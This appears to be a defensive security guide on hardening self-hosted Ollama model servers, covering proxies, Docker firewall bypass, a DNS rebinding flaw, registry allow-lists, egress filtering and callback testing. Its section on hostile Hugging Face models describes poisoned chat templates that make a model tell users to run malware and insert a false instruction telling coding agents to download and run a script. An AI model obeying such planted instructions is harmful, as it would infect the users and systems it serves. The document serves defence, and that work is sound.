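The proxy should list the paths it allows and refuse the rest. If it lists forbidden paths instead, any management call added by an Ollama update will be open to every user. Administrators can still download models by logging in to the machine and running "ollama pull" there.

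Pushing models should have the strictest rule because a registry allow-list may not make it safe. Itach and Luz note that a caller can push models to ollama.com under the owner's account, and most operators would approve that host.

Image addresses in chat requests, the route an attacker tried against LMDeploy, still get through.

### Docker can bypass the host's firewall

Ollama's Docker example publishes port 11434 with "-p 11434:11434", and Cornelißen notes that this makes it reachable from outside the machine. The port stays open even if an operator blocks it in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, so the operator may wrongly assume that it is closed.

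Linux applies one chain of firewall rules, INPUT, to packets meant for the machine itself and another, FORWARD, to packets it passes on. Virtua Cloud's *Fix Docker Bypassing UFW* explains that ufw's rules are in the INPUT chain. Docker redirects packets for a published port to the container, so they go through FORWARD and never reach ufw's rules. Baeldung describes the same bypass on a machine whose default rule denies all incoming traffic.

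The simplest fix is to publish the port as "-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434", including in Compose files, which describe a set of containers. Cornelißen adds that before Docker 28.0.0, machines on the same local network segment could still reach a port published this way, so older versions need updating too.

Operators who want to publish the port on only one internal network can give the host's address on that network in place of 127.0.0.1, but Docker warns that this may not be enough. If the host connects to two networks and forwards traffic between them, a machine on the other network can reach the port by routing through the host.

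An operator who needs finer control can add firewall rules to the DOCKER-USER chain, which Docker reserves for this purpose. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* advises against changing the rules Docker creates. It also says that Docker creates no rules for containers that use the host's network directly, so ufw should work normally for those. A cloud provider's firewall avoids the problem because it blocks the traffic before it reaches the machine.

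### How a web page reached a local Ollama server

CVE-2026-65105, the NemoClaw flaw, shows how an attacker can call Ollama's API without any network route to it. NemoClaw runs an AI agent in a container, and a container normally can't reach a program that listens on the host's 127.0.0.1, so NemoClaw started Ollama on 0.0.0.0. Itach and Luz note that the installer still printed "Using Ollama on localhost:11434", which gave users little reason to suspect that other machines could reach Ollama.

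Anyone on the same local network could then call the API directly. An attacker elsewhere could use DNS rebinding, which exploits how browsers separate websites. A browser normally stops a page on one site from reading another site's replies. It tells the sites apart by host name and port, and doesn't consider which IP address the name leads to. The attack goes like this:

1. The victim visits the attacker's domain on port 11434, and the browser loads a page from the attacker's server.
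2. The attacker's DNS server changes the domain's address to 127.0.0.1.
3. A script on the page sends a request to the same domain and port. The browser looks up the name again and connects to the victim's own Ollama server.
4. The name and port haven't changed, so the browser lets the script read Ollama's reply.

Ollama has two checks against requests from web pages. One reads the Host header, which contains the hostname from the requested URL, and refuses requests for names that aren't local. This would stop the attack, because the header contains the attacker's domain. Ollama added the check after *Technical Advisory* (Doussot, 2024), published by NCC Group, reported a similar attack. But Ollama skips the check whenever it listens on a non-local address, presumably because the names clients will use for a networked server can't be predicted.

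The remaining check compares the Host header with the Origin header, which names the site the script came from. Both contain the attacker's domain, so they match and Ollama accepts the request.

Setting OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0 therefore opens the port to the network and turns off the check that protects against rebinding. A firewall can block the network access but not a rebinding attack, because the attack's requests come from a browser on the same machine.

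Ollama's Docker image probably has the same weakness even with its port published only on 127.0.0.1. Inside the container, Ollama still listens on a non-local address, so it would skip the Host check. This matters mainly on a developer's workstation, since people rarely browse the web on a server.

A proxy that requires a token would stop the attack, because the page doesn't have the token. A saved browser login wouldn't help the attacker either, because the browser saves it for the proxy's real name and won't send it to the attacker's domain. A rule that admits callers by IP address would not stop the attack, because the request comes from an approved machine.

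Itach and Luz list /api/pull only as a way to fill the disk, but a script that can call /api/pull can also name a registry. One visit to a web page with such a script could therefore make a server phone home even if no outsider can connect to it.

It isn't clear whether Windows users have a fix. Luz told The Hacker News that NemoClaw version 0.0.35 fixed the problem on macOS and Linux, while the Windows route had only a warning. Two days later, eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reported that NVIDIA had patched the flaw. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity and says nobody had reported an attack when Oasis Security disclosed it. Windows users should check which address Ollama is listening on, whatever version of NemoClaw they have.

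### Ollama has no documented registry allow-list

GreyNoise and Zenity Labs both advise configuring Ollama to accept models only from trusted registries. The advice is sound, but operators can't follow it within Ollama itself. Neither company names a setting that does this, and Ollama's FAQ doesn't describe one.

Ollama's OLLAMA_ORIGINS setting has no effect on registries. The personal notes in 1995parham-learning describe it as "a comma separated list of allowed origins", which are the websites whose pages may call Ollama. OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD turns off cloud models and web search, and the FAQ doesn't mention any effect on pulls.

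A later version could add an allow-list. Operators can check by running "ollama serve --help", which, according to Ollama's command reference, lists the variables that the installed version accepts.

Software that sits in front of Ollama may have its own list of allowed models. Llama Stack's *remote::ollama* documents an option called allowed_models, which limits the models that Llama Stack registers from an Ollama server. If the operator leaves it empty, every model is allowed. The option only restricts what Llama Stack's users can run, so a caller who reaches Ollama directly can still pull anything.

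### Where to enforce the list

An operator can enforce a registry allow-list outside Ollama with a mirror, a proxy that reads each request to pull a model, or the cluster's rules for container images, though those rules don't cover models that Ollama pulls.

#### A proxy that reads the request

The proxy can read the model reference in a pull request and refuse anything that isn't on the list, before Ollama looks up the name.

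The difficulty is making the proxy read the request the same way Ollama does. vLLM's allow-list failed because two pieces of software interpreted a backslash differently. With Ollama, a caller could put an approved model in the "model" field and a hostile address in the "name" field. Ollama is written in Go, whose standard JSON decoder also accepts any capitalization in field names, so a proxy that checks only for "name" could miss "Name".

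The proxy is safer if it writes its own request to Ollama instead of forwarding the caller's. It can compare the requested model with a short list of complete references and, if one matches exactly, send a request that contains only the approved reference and leaves out "insecure". The proxy should handle the create call the same way or block it completely, since that call can also make Ollama contact an outside address.

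The proxy can't see redirects, so those still need a rule on outbound connections.

#### A mirror

With a mirror, administrators choose the models in advance. JFrog's *Discover and Allow Models* describes a commercial version in which only administrators can allow a model, one project at a time. A separate page lists AI models that people in the organisation use without going through the catalogue.

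A local cache doesn't necessarily work as an allow-list. A small caching program for Ollama, whose instructions are on Ecosyste.ms, checks whether it has a requested file and queues a download if it doesn't. This saves bandwidth, but nobody reviews a model before the cache fetches it.

Under these instructions, users have to write the cache's address in front of each model name, because Ollama has no setting for a different default registry. The developer asks readers to support a proposed change that would add one. Without that setting, someone who types "gemma3" will still get the model from Ollama's public registry unless the network blocks the connection.

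The cache also uses plain HTTP, so every pull needs the "insecure" option, which makes normal pulls look like phone-home requests. Giving the cache a proper certificate avoids that.

A catalogue may also control only what users see. Red Hat's *Manage and govern model catalog sources in the OpenShift AI dashboard* describes patterns that include models in the catalogue or exclude them from it. Hiding a model there wouldn't stop a server with internet access from downloading it from another source.

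#### Cluster rules for container images

Clusters can check a container's configuration before accepting it, a step called *admission*. ATO Pathways, a compliance guide, describes a related rule in Red Hat's OpenShift that limits which registries ordinary users can import container images from. DataRobot, an AI platform vendor, makes a similar check in its own API.

These rules apply to the image that contains Ollama. Once the container is running, the cluster doesn't check the model references in its pulls.

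Even for container images, DataRobot's *Networking & security* shows how much depends on the details:

- The check is off by default, and the lists have no effect until an administrator turns it on.
- DataRobot runs the check only when someone creates, updates or copies an item. If an administrator removes a registry from the list, existing workloads that use it carry on.
- It removes the tag and digest before comparing, so it can't approve one version of an image and refuse another.
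- The default list accepts every publisher on Docker Hub except DataRobot's own accounts.

Docker's equivalent for developers' computers has different gaps. *Registry Access Management* describes a host name filter for Docker Desktop users with a business subscription. The filter doesn't cover IP addresses or some ways of building images. Changes to it can take up to 24 hours to reach users, who may be able to avoid it by signing out unless their company enforces sign-in.

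Docker also tells administrators to list every host that a registry redirects to. Its example for Amazon's registry includes amazonaws.com and s3.amazonaws.com. Amazon's other customers, who could include an attacker, also store files under those names. An allow-list meant for one company registry then also covers storage that strangers control.

The four enforcement points compare as follows:

| Where | What it checks | Main gap |
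|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Nothing, as no setting is documented | Accepts any registry |
| Proxy in front of Ollama | The reference in each request | Can't see redirects, and callers may find a way around it |
| Mirror | Each model, before anyone can download it | Needs a network rule to stop pulls from elsewhere |
| Cluster rule | The container image's reference | Doesn't see models pulled by a running container |

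For most Ollama servers, the best combination is a proxy that blocks ordinary users from pull and a network that lets the server reach only one registry, a mirror. The proxy then doesn't have to interpret model references, which would otherwise be its hardest task.

### One allow-list and five references

Suppose a company approves one model, "helper", from a publisher called example-lab on Hugging Face. Ollama users can download it with the reference hf.co/example-lab/helper:q4. An administrator records the digest of the model's manifest on the day of approval. Any change to the weights or template would change that digest.

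The table shows what happens to five requests if the company checks only the host, the host and publisher, or all three:

| Reference | Host only | Host and publisher | Host, publisher and digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| hf.co/example-lab/helper:q4, unchanged | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| hf.co/new-user/helper:q4 | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| hf.co.example.net/example-lab/helper:q4 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
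| 203.0.113.7:8080/example-lab/helper:q4 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| hf.co/example-lab/helper:q4, with changed contents | Accept | Accept | Refuse |

Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face, so a list that contains only hf.co accepts models from every user on the site. It would allow the request for new-user's model.

The lookalike host, hf.co.example.net, tests how the company compares names. Whoever owns example.net controls it, but a check that only looks for "hf.co" at the start of the reference would accept it. Wildcards can cause a similar mistake, because in some pattern languages a star also matches slashes. A pattern such as "\*.example.com/\*" could then match a reference with a different host and "x.example.com/" later in its path. Comparing the complete host name avoids both problems.

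A bare IP address fails an exact comparison without needing a special rule. A filter that works through DNS, like Docker's, would miss it.

A tag is a label that the publisher can move to a different file, so only checking the digest reveals whether the contents of an approved tag have changed. Rancher Desktop, another program for running containers on a developer's computer, accepts tags in its list of allowed images. According to its documentation, however, filtering by tag doesn't work unless the administrator also adds the matching digests, which is impractical.

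Checking the digest can't replace checking the host, because the server has to contact the registry before it can check the digest. The digest a registry reports is also unverified until the client has hashed the downloaded bytes. ATO Pathways gives this as the reason for OpenShift's import rule, since someone who runs a malicious registry can claim to be serving the digests of legitimate files.

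An Ollama reference can't include a digest, so the company would have to make this comparison in its mirror. Without a mirror, an administrator can compare the digest in Ollama's model list after pulling the model and before letting anyone use it.

### What signatures add

Digest pinning requires the company to approve every new version by hand. A *digital signature* can reduce that work. The publisher signs the manifest's digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine. The company could then accept any version that example-lab has signed.

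In the table's last case, a signature helps if an intruder has broken into example-lab's Hugging Face account and replaced the model, because the intruder can't validly sign the new version without the private key. A signature doesn't help if the intruder also stole the key or if example-lab made the harmful change itself. The unknown publisher could sign a hostile model too, so the company still has to decide whose keys to trust.

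A company can also sign models with its own key after reviewing them. The signature records that the company approved that exact file, which protects against tampering with the mirror. Ollama's FAQ doesn't mention a signature check on pulls, so the company has to check signatures when a model enters the mirror or in a separate step before use.

### Hostile models on an approved host

Düzgün, a security researcher, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models with 2,428 downloads. The title slightly overstates the number of victims, because one person can download a model several times.

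Five models amount to about one in every 655,000 repositories, so a randomly chosen model is very unlikely to be one of them. But the scan found only malicious models still online that day, and it looked only for particular tricks in GGUF files, so five is a minimum for the number of hostile models that Hugging Face has served.

Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. Each contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The program was stored after the model's weights, in a part of the file that the software loading the model never reads. On the day of the scan, Mir2k changed both models' chat templates so that the models would begin their answers with a command for the user to run. The command extracts the hidden program from the model file and starts it.

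This is a real example of an approved tag whose contents change. A company that had pinned the earlier digest would not have received the new template, but it would still have had the hidden program on disk, because Mir2k had put it in the original upload. Pinning only prevents a file from changing, so it doesn't protect against a file that was already harmful when somebody approved it.

The other actor, timdedid, targeted coding agents. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a false instruction for the agent to download and run a script.

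These attacks might not work fully on a shared Ollama server. Mir2k's command looks for the model file on the computer where the user runs the command, but a shared server keeps the file on a different machine. The malicious templates are also written in Jinja2, while Ollama's use Go's template language, according to Itach and Luz. A developer who runs the model in LM Studio on a Windows laptop is a more likely victim.

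A model's popularity is a poor reason to approve it. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of an OpenAI release and included a script that installed password-stealing malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository was among the top trending on Hugging Face, with more than 200,000 downloads. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the numbers were probably inflated and that researchers found six more repositories with similar code. A check on the publisher would have blocked the copy, since Open-OSS is not OpenAI's account.

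Someone therefore has to inspect each model before it goes into the mirror. Düzgün offers a free tool, gguf-radar, that looks for suspicious templates and hidden data without running the model. It can also rebuild the file without them, leaving the weights unchanged. The rebuilt file has a different digest, which is the one to record. Ordinary antivirus software may not be enough, because one of Mir2k's models contained the program in compressed form with no recognisable signature.

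The inspection has to use the downloaded file. Pillar Security, which demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in 2025, warns that attackers can make a repository display a clean template online while the file contains a different one.

Administrators should also rescan the mirror's models when better tools appear. A scanner that looked only at templates would have passed Mir2k's models before 26 November, and a company that never rechecks its approved models would still be serving them.

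## Filtering outbound connections

A proxy in front of Ollama can't detect where an approved registry redirects a download, and it lets through chat requests that contain image addresses. An egress filter covers both cases because it acts on the server's outbound connections, whichever feature caused them.

### Why most servers can connect anywhere

Cloud platforms usually allow outgoing connections, even where they block incoming ones. In a new Google Cloud network, one implied rule blocks all incoming connections and another lets every machine send traffic to almost any address, according to Google Cloud's *Allow egress traffic using a global network firewall policy*. In Amazon's cloud, AWS, the default firewall rules for each new private network (a virtual private cloud, or *VPC*) allow all outbound traffic, according to AWS's *Restricting a VPC’s outbound traffic*. Kubernetes also allows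 all outbound traffic by default from its *pods*, the small groups of containers that it runs together.

This is convenient because a new machine has to install packages and reach other services, and the provider can't know which ones. Some products also depend on it. Google Cloud's *Automatically created firewall rules* explains that its Kubernetes service creates rules only for incoming traffic and relies on the implied rule for outgoing traffic. An operator who blocks all outbound traffic may have to add rules so that the cluster's machines can communicate.

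An inference server can run a loaded model without contacting any other machine. Callers open the connections to it, and firewalls normally let replies out on those connections, so blocking new outbound connections doesn't stop the server from answering. It may still need to send logs and set its clock, but both of those services can be internal. If another machine supplies the models, many inference servers need no outside destination.

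### Closing the network in stages

1. Record the server's legitimate connections, including those it makes at start-up.
2. Choose where to enforce the rules: on the machine, in the cluster, at a proxy or at the edge of the network.
3. Apply default deny, first in a mode that only logs what it would block, if the product has one.
4. Add an exception for each connection that the server needs, as narrow as the product allows.
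5. Move downloads to another machine where possible, and delete the exceptions that allowed them.

Amazon's Network Firewall can help with the first step by producing a traffic report and turning it into a list of allowed domains. AWS's *Document history for Amazon Network Firewall* dates this feature to February 2025. If strangers have already been sending pulls to the server, the report could include an attacker's registry, so someone has to review every entry.

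For the third step, CoreWeave, a cloud provider for AI companies, recommends the audit mode in Cilium, a network plugin for Kubernetes. This mode logs connections that break the new rules but doesn't block them. The operator must restart Cilium to turn it on, and CoreWeave warns that reading the setting back doesn't confirm that the running software has adopted it. CoreWeave also advises starting with one section of a cluster and expanding once the log matches the expected traffic. The audit period should be short because the server remains open to callbacks until it ends.

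Exceptions can fail if the rules are in the wrong order. Google Cloud applies rules with lower numbers first, so the rule that blocks everything needs a higher number than the exceptions. Order makes no difference in Kubernetes' standard policies. A connection can leave a pod if any policy for that pod allows it, so one overly broad policy can allow connections that a stricter one leaves out.

### Four ways to filter

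#### IP and port rules

The firewall compares the numeric address and port of each connection with a list. It doesn't need the hostname the caller gave, so it checks a connection to a bare IP address in the same way.

These rules work well for a mirror with a fixed address but badly for a public registry whose addresses keep changing. AWS recommends filtering by host name in such cases.

#### DNS filtering

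A filtering DNS service answers only for approved names, so the model server never gets an address for any other name. AWS's *How Resolver DNS Firewall works* calls this a "walled garden" and notes that the filter examines only names. It doesn't inspect the connection that follows.

Turning on Amazon's DNS filter does not by itself limit lookups to approved domains. AWS's *Secure your Amazon VPC DNS resolution with Amazon Route 53 Resolver DNS* explains that the filter lets through any query that no rule matches. To limit lookups to approved domains, the operator has to add a final rule that blocks every name the earlier rules don't allow.

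A filter can also block a registry that the operator has approved. A registry's name is often an alias for a name at a content delivery network, a company that serves files from many locations. By default, Amazon's filter checks every name in the chain of aliases, so the operator must either approve them all or set the filter to allow whatever the first name leads to.

#### A firewall or proxy that checks host names

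A host-name firewall on the outbound route reads the host name in each request. According to AWS's *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall*, it reads the Host header in plain HTTP and the *Server Name Indication* (SNI) in HTTPS. The SNI is the host name that the client sends at the start of a connection, before encryption begins.

By default, Amazon's firewall accepts the domain name a connection gives without checking that the destination belongs to that domain. Malware could therefore give an approved name while connecting somewhere else. An unmodified Ollama server wouldn't normally do this, because it takes the name from the address it is about to contact. In October 2026, AWS documented an optional check that the destination's IP address came from a lookup of the approved domain.

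With an explicit proxy, the server sends the host name to the proxy, which looks it up and makes the connection. The server then needs no route to the internet and no outside DNS. The network still has to block direct connections, because some requests may not use the proxy. Go programs such as Ollama normally take their proxy for https addresses from HTTPS_PROXY and their proxy for http addresses from a separate setting. If the operator sets only HTTPS_PROXY, a pull from a plain HTTP address would try to connect directly.

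#### No internet route

The server's network has no path to the internet. A separate machine fetches models and, once someone approves them, places them in the mirror, where the server can reach them.

That machine needs an egress filter too, and it shouldn't download whatever the inference server requests. A cache that fetches missing models on demand lets a caller indirectly reach the outside registry, including any account an attacker has there.

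### Eight destinations compared

The grid shows how each design handles eight destinations when an operator uses it alone, under these assumptions:

- The IP rules allow HTTPS to the registry's current addresses and block other connections, including internal ones.
- The DNS filter answers only for the registry and its storage hosts, with no firewall behind it.
- The host-name firewall stands at the edge of the network and allows the same names. The server uses the cloud's ordinary DNS service.
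- The server without an internet route can reach anything on its internal network and also uses the cloud's DNS service.

| Destination | IP and port rules | DNS filtering | Host-name firewall | No internet route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved registry on shared hosting | Allowed until its addresses change | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked, so the server uses the mirror |
| Unknown domain | Blocked, unless it shares an approved address | Blocked | Blocked, but the first packets may get out | Blocked |
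| Bare public IP address | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked if the rules cover HTTP and HTTPS | Blocked |
| Tunnel service | Blocked, unless it shares an approved address | Blocked | Blocked, but the first packets may get out | Blocked |
| Internal machine | Blocked | Allowed by IP address | Allowed | Allowed |
| Cloud metadata address | Depends on the cloud | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Attacker's account on the approved host | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
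| Callback by DNS lookup alone | Gets out | Blocked | Gets out | May get out |

A server with no internet route can still reach internal machines, the metadata address and DNS. IP rules on the server itself can block the first two, and a DNS filter can handle the third.

### How a lookup gets out when the connection can't

Suppose a caller asks Ollama to pull from k7f2.attacker.example, a name used for this server alone. The firewall blocks every connection to the internet, and the attacker still gets a callback:

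1. Ollama asks the network's DNS service for the address of k7f2.attacker.example.
2. The DNS service doesn't know the answer. It has its own connection to the internet, so it asks the name server responsible for attacker.example.
3. The attacker runs that name server, which records the full name, including "k7f2".
4. The answer comes back, Ollama tries to connect, and the firewall stops it.

The server never contacted the attacker. The DNS service passed the question on, and the server's firewall rules don't apply to the DNS service.

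In AWS, ordinary firewall rules can't fix this. AWS's *Understanding Amazon DNS* states that security groups and network ACLs, the two basic kinds, can't filter traffic to Amazon's DNS server. AWS also notes that lookups succeed even in a network with no internet gateway. This is why the last cell of the grid is marked "May get out" for a server that otherwise looks completely cut off.

Docker had a similar problem with its "internal" networks, which are supposed to block containers from reaching outside networks. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-29018* explains that Docker's background program could forward a container's DNS lookups to an outside name server from the host, bypassing the container's own network. Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, fixed this in versions 26.0.0, 25.0.4 and 23.0.11.

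An attacker who receives just a DNS callback learns only that the server processed the name. The attacker wrote the name, so the lookup contains nothing secret, and it normally comes from the DNS service's address instead of the server's. The risk grows once an attacker can run code on the server, because the code can put stolen data into the names it looks up.

An operator can close this path with a DNS filter that blocks every name except the approved ones. A server that contacts only a few internal machines may not need DNS, because the operator can list their names and addresses in the server's hosts file.

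### What slips past a host-name check

The host-name firewall blocks connections to a bare IP address only if its rules cover the protocol in use. Amazon's allow-list for HTTPS blocks unapproved HTTPS connections but doesn't affect plain HTTP, which needs its own entry. Ollama's "insecure" option permits plain HTTP, so an operator who lists only HTTPS still allows the kind of request Zenity's honeypots recorded. Even with both entries, Amazon's list doesn't block other protocols, and under one of the firewall's two rule-ordering modes it doesn't block unmatched traffic at all. A separate rule should drop everything the list doesn't allow.

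A client sends the SNI only after it opens a connection, so a firewall that filters by name may let the first packets through before it can check the name. An attacker who sees those packets knows that the server can reach the internet, even if the firewall then cuts the connection. AWS describes an option called session holding, which delays the outbound connection until the firewall has checked the name. It has been available since September 2025, but only to customers who also set up TLS inspection, which decrypts traffic at the firewall.

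A central firewall can also miss whole networks. By default, Amazon's domain lists inspect only traffic from the firewall's own VPC. If a company sends traffic from several VPCs through one firewall, it has to add the others to the HOME_NET setting.

### Shared addresses and shared hosts

Many sites can share one IP address. A delivery network or storage provider distinguishes them by the host name in the request, which an IP rule doesn't check. An IP rule that allows connections to the approved registry may therefore also allow connections to an unknown domain or tunnel service that uses the same provider.

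The same weakness can affect products that accept host names. Baseten lets customers list domains, but it enforces the list by looking up each one and allowing traffic to the resulting IP addresses. It doesn't inspect the name in the outgoing request. Baseten gives the example of Amazon S3, where approving one storage bucket also allows traffic to others at the same addresses. An attacker can rent a bucket at those addresses.

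An attacker's account on the approved host is harder to block, because the host's name and address are both on the list. Only the path differs, for example with "new-user" in place of the approved publisher's name, and HTTPS encrypts the path. A firewall with TLS inspection could read it, but the server would have to trust the firewall's certificate, and the firewall could then read everything else the server sends through it. A mirror is simpler, because the server can't reach the public host at all, including the attacker's account.

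### Internal machines and the metadata address

Connections between two internal machines don't pass through a firewall at the edge of the network, so the firewall can't stop a pull or a redirect that leads to an internal database. Removing the internet route doesn't stop it either. The operator needs filtering rules on the server itself or in the cluster.

These rules also make it harder for attackers to map the network using error messages. If the firewall silently drops every unapproved connection, a pull aimed at a live database fails the same way as one aimed at an unused address.

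The *metadata address*, 169.254.169.254, needs separate attention. Cloud machines use it to get information about themselves, often including temporary credentials for the cloud account. Google Cloud always lets a machine reach this address, regardless of the customer's firewall rules.

A firewall rule on the machine can still block connections to the metadata service. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* shows a rule that blocks any program running under the web server's user account. The same approach should work for Ollama installed directly on Linux. It wouldn't work for Ollama in an ordinary Docker container, because Linux treats the container's packets as forwarded traffic and doesn't match them to a user account. In that case, the blocking rule belongs in Docker's DOCKER-USER chain.

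Operators on AWS should also require IMDSv2, the newer version of the instance metadata service. It returns information only to a program that has first requested a session token, which an ordinary download doesn't do.

Rules that allow the internet but exclude internal addresses can easily miss the metadata address. DataRobot's default allows every address except the three standard private ranges, which begin with 10, with 192.168, and with 172.16 to 172.31. The metadata address is outside all three, so anyone who copies this pattern should add it to the exclusions.

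### Kubernetes network policies

A Kubernetes *network policy* is a set of traffic rules for a group of pods, based on IP addresses, ports and the labels of other pods. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that a policy that selects every pod in a namespace (a section of the cluster) and allows no outbound traffic creates default deny for that namespace. This also blocks DNS, which is useful if the server needs no lookups. Operators often allow DNS again because something stops working, and callbacks can then leave as lookups through the cluster's DNS service.

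Several limits affect an inference server:

- A policy has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin supports it, and Kubernetes accepts the policy either way.
- A pod can always reach the node it runs on.
- Many plugins ignore policies for pods that use the node's own network.
- A pod created just after a new policy may start unprotected, until the plugin has processed the policy.
- As of version 1.35, standard policies can't log blocked connections or use host names.

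Some extensions let network policies filter connections by host name. In June 2026, Seetharaman (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*, introduced ClusterNetworkPolicy, a kind of policy that applies across a cluster. Kubernetes' *NPEP-133* proposes letting ClusterNetworkPolicy rules allow connections to named domains, with a default-deny rule beneath them. AWS already offers such rules in its managed Kubernetes service, according to its *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (2025). Cilium has them too, but CoreWeave notes that they work on its platform only if the enable-bpf-tproxy setting, which is on by default, is turned off.

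Under the proposal, the plugin can monitor DNS responses and allow connections to the addresses returned for an approved domain. If it misses an address, it blocks a legitimate connection, which is inconvenient but safe. If a rule denied a domain instead, a missed address would let a forbidden connection through, so the proposal covers rules that allow domains but not rules that deny them.

The design can't distinguish between two domains that share an IP address. It also deliberately doesn't filter DNS lookups, so a pod that may connect only to kubernetes.io can still look up wikipedia.org or an attacker's domain. An operator who uses host-name policies to stop callbacks also needs a DNS filter.

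### Tying a destination to one program

Some controls let only a named program connect to a given destination. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI coding agent to only* (2026) describes this in OpenShell, a product that confines AI agents. A policy can let Python's package installer, pip, reach Python's package registry on port 443 while blocking the agent itself from making the same connection.

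This fits a vLLM server well. A download tool can fetch the weights under its own permission before vLLM starts, and vLLM gets no access to the registry.

Filtering outbound connections is less effective for Ollama because the same program runs and downloads models. The "ollama pull" command only passes the request to the Ollama server, which makes the connection. A rule that lets the server reach a registry therefore allows a stranger's pull as well as an administrator's. To separate the two, the operator could run a second instance of Ollama for downloads, on a machine or account that users can't reach, and copy the finished models to the main server.

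### Blocking known OAST domains

GreyNoise advises operators to block seven families of OAST domains at the DNS level, including names that end in oast.live, oast.fun and oast.site. The seven families cover the callback domains its honeypots recorded.

The advice is easy to follow and would have worked against that campaign. Few inference servers have a legitimate reason to contact these domains. Blocking them at DNS also stops the lookup, which many firewalls that look stronger fail to block. A blocked lookup is also a useful warning, since it probably means somebody has found a way to give the server an address.

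Blocking a list of OAST domains doesn't stop a caller who uses any other destination. A new domain costs a few dollars, and a bare IP address needs no DNS lookup. Rapid7's scan found bare IP addresses and tunnel services in the model names on real servers, and the list would have stopped none of those. GreyNoise also recommends egress filtering, so it doesn't present the list as sufficient.

The block can also mislead an operator who tests the egress filter with one of the seven families. The operator will see no callback and may conclude that the filter works, even if every other domain is still reachable. On a server that denies DNS lookups by default, the list blocks nothing extra and only helps label lookups of the listed domains in the log.

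### A policy for one server

Suppose a company runs one Ollama server at 10.20.0.5. Users reach it through a proxy that checks their login, and its models come from a mirror. The rules, in order, could be:

| Rule | Traffic | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replies on connections that another rule has allowed | Allow |
| 2 | Login proxy (10.20.0.4) to Ollama, port 11434 | Allow |
| 3 | Administrators' machine (10.20.0.6) to the server, port 22 | Allow |
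| 4 | Server to the mirror (10.20.0.10), port 443 | Allow only while adding models |
| 5 | Server to the log collector (10.20.0.11), port 6514 | Allow |
| 6 | Server to the time server (10.20.0.12), port 123 | Allow |
| 7 | All other traffic to or from other machines, IPv4 and IPv6, including DNS and the metadata address | Drop and log |

The server's hosts file contains the names of the mirror, the log collector and the time server. The mirror needs a name as well as an address so that Ollama can check its certificate.

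If an attacker gets past the login proxy and requests a pull from an unknown domain, the lookup fails because rule 7 blocks DNS. If the attacker uses an IP address instead, no lookup is needed, but rule 7 drops the connection. Rule 7 also drops connections to the company's database and the metadata address, whether the address came from the caller or from a redirect. The attacker could still pull an approved model from the mirror during an update.

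The company should apply these rules both on the machine and in the cloud firewall. The rules on the machine can block Amazon's DNS server and the metadata address, which the cloud firewall may not be able to do. If Ollama runs in Docker, the machine's rules have to cover both the host's traffic and the containers' forwarded traffic. An attacker who gains full control of the machine can delete its rules, so the cloud firewall should enforce as many of them as it can. A DNS filter that blocks every name would cover the DNS lookups that the cloud firewall may not be able to block.

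The company should remove rule 4 between updates. Ollama keeps its models on disk and doesn't need the mirror to restart. After removing the rule, the company should restart Ollama or close its open connections, since rule 1 would otherwise let an existing download continue.

Some common shortcuts would weaken this policy. AWS provides its DNS server at 169.254.169.253, one number below the metadata address, so an exception for the whole 169.254.169.0/24 range would restore DNS but also allow access to the metadata service. Rules written only for IPv4 would still let the server connect over IPv6 if the network supports it.

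### What default deny breaks

Baseten's restrictions cover weight downloads, package installations at start-up and the model code's calls to outside services. A request to any host missing from the list of allowed hosts fails. For some deployments, Baseten's upload tool warns about missing hosts and asks whether to continue, but in an automated upload it gives the warning without asking. The customer may then discover the problem when the model doesn't start.

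The failure can also come long after the change. Delivery networks add and rename hosts, as Hugging Face has done, so a list that once worked may later block a restart. Customers can't edit Baseten's lists on a running deployment, so they have to deploy a new version, which makes an outage slow to fix. Baseten suggests avoiding the downloads by storing the weights when building the deployment or loading them through its own delivery network.

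A small mistake in the configuration can reverse its effect. In Baseten's file, setting both lists to null blocks all outbound traffic, but setting the section that contains them to null allows all of it. Operators should therefore test which outbound connections are actually blocked.

Outbound filtering can also break internal services. DataRobot warns that its default rules silently block databases and file storage at private addresses on customers' own clusters. Opening a whole private range would restore access, but it would also let a forced pull reach every machine in that range. DataRobot's example instead allows one small range on one port.

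A service that has to fetch pictures from any website can't use a short allow-list for those fetches. Its operator can move them to a separate machine that holds no credentials and can reach public sites but not internal addresses. An attacker would still get callbacks from that machine but couldn't reach anything valuable through it.

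## Testing the controls, spotting attempts and responding

A firewall rule can look correct and still let connections out, for example because it covers only IPv4. An operator can test the rule by sending the server harmless pull requests that name a *listener*, a machine that records every connection it receives, and then checking whether the server connected to it.

### Preparing a safe test

Testers should use this method only on servers they are responsible for and with a listener they own. A public OAST service would put the server's address in someone else's logs, and a DNS block on OAST domains could spoil the test.

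The listener should record bare connections as well as web requests, because a server may connect, reject the certificate and disconnect before sending a request. It should answer every request with "not found", so that the server downloads nothing. The tester also needs the logs from the name server for the listener's domain, and a new subdomain for each test, since a DNS service may answer a repeated query from its cache without contacting the name server.

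The model reference needs a host, a namespace and a model, as in "http://t1.listener.example/test/none". The tester turns "insecure" on and "stream", which is on by default, off. Ollama's *Errors* explains that if an error occurs after a streamed reply has begun, the status code doesn't change, so a failed pull can show 200, the code for success. With streaming off, the tester gets a single reply with the final result.

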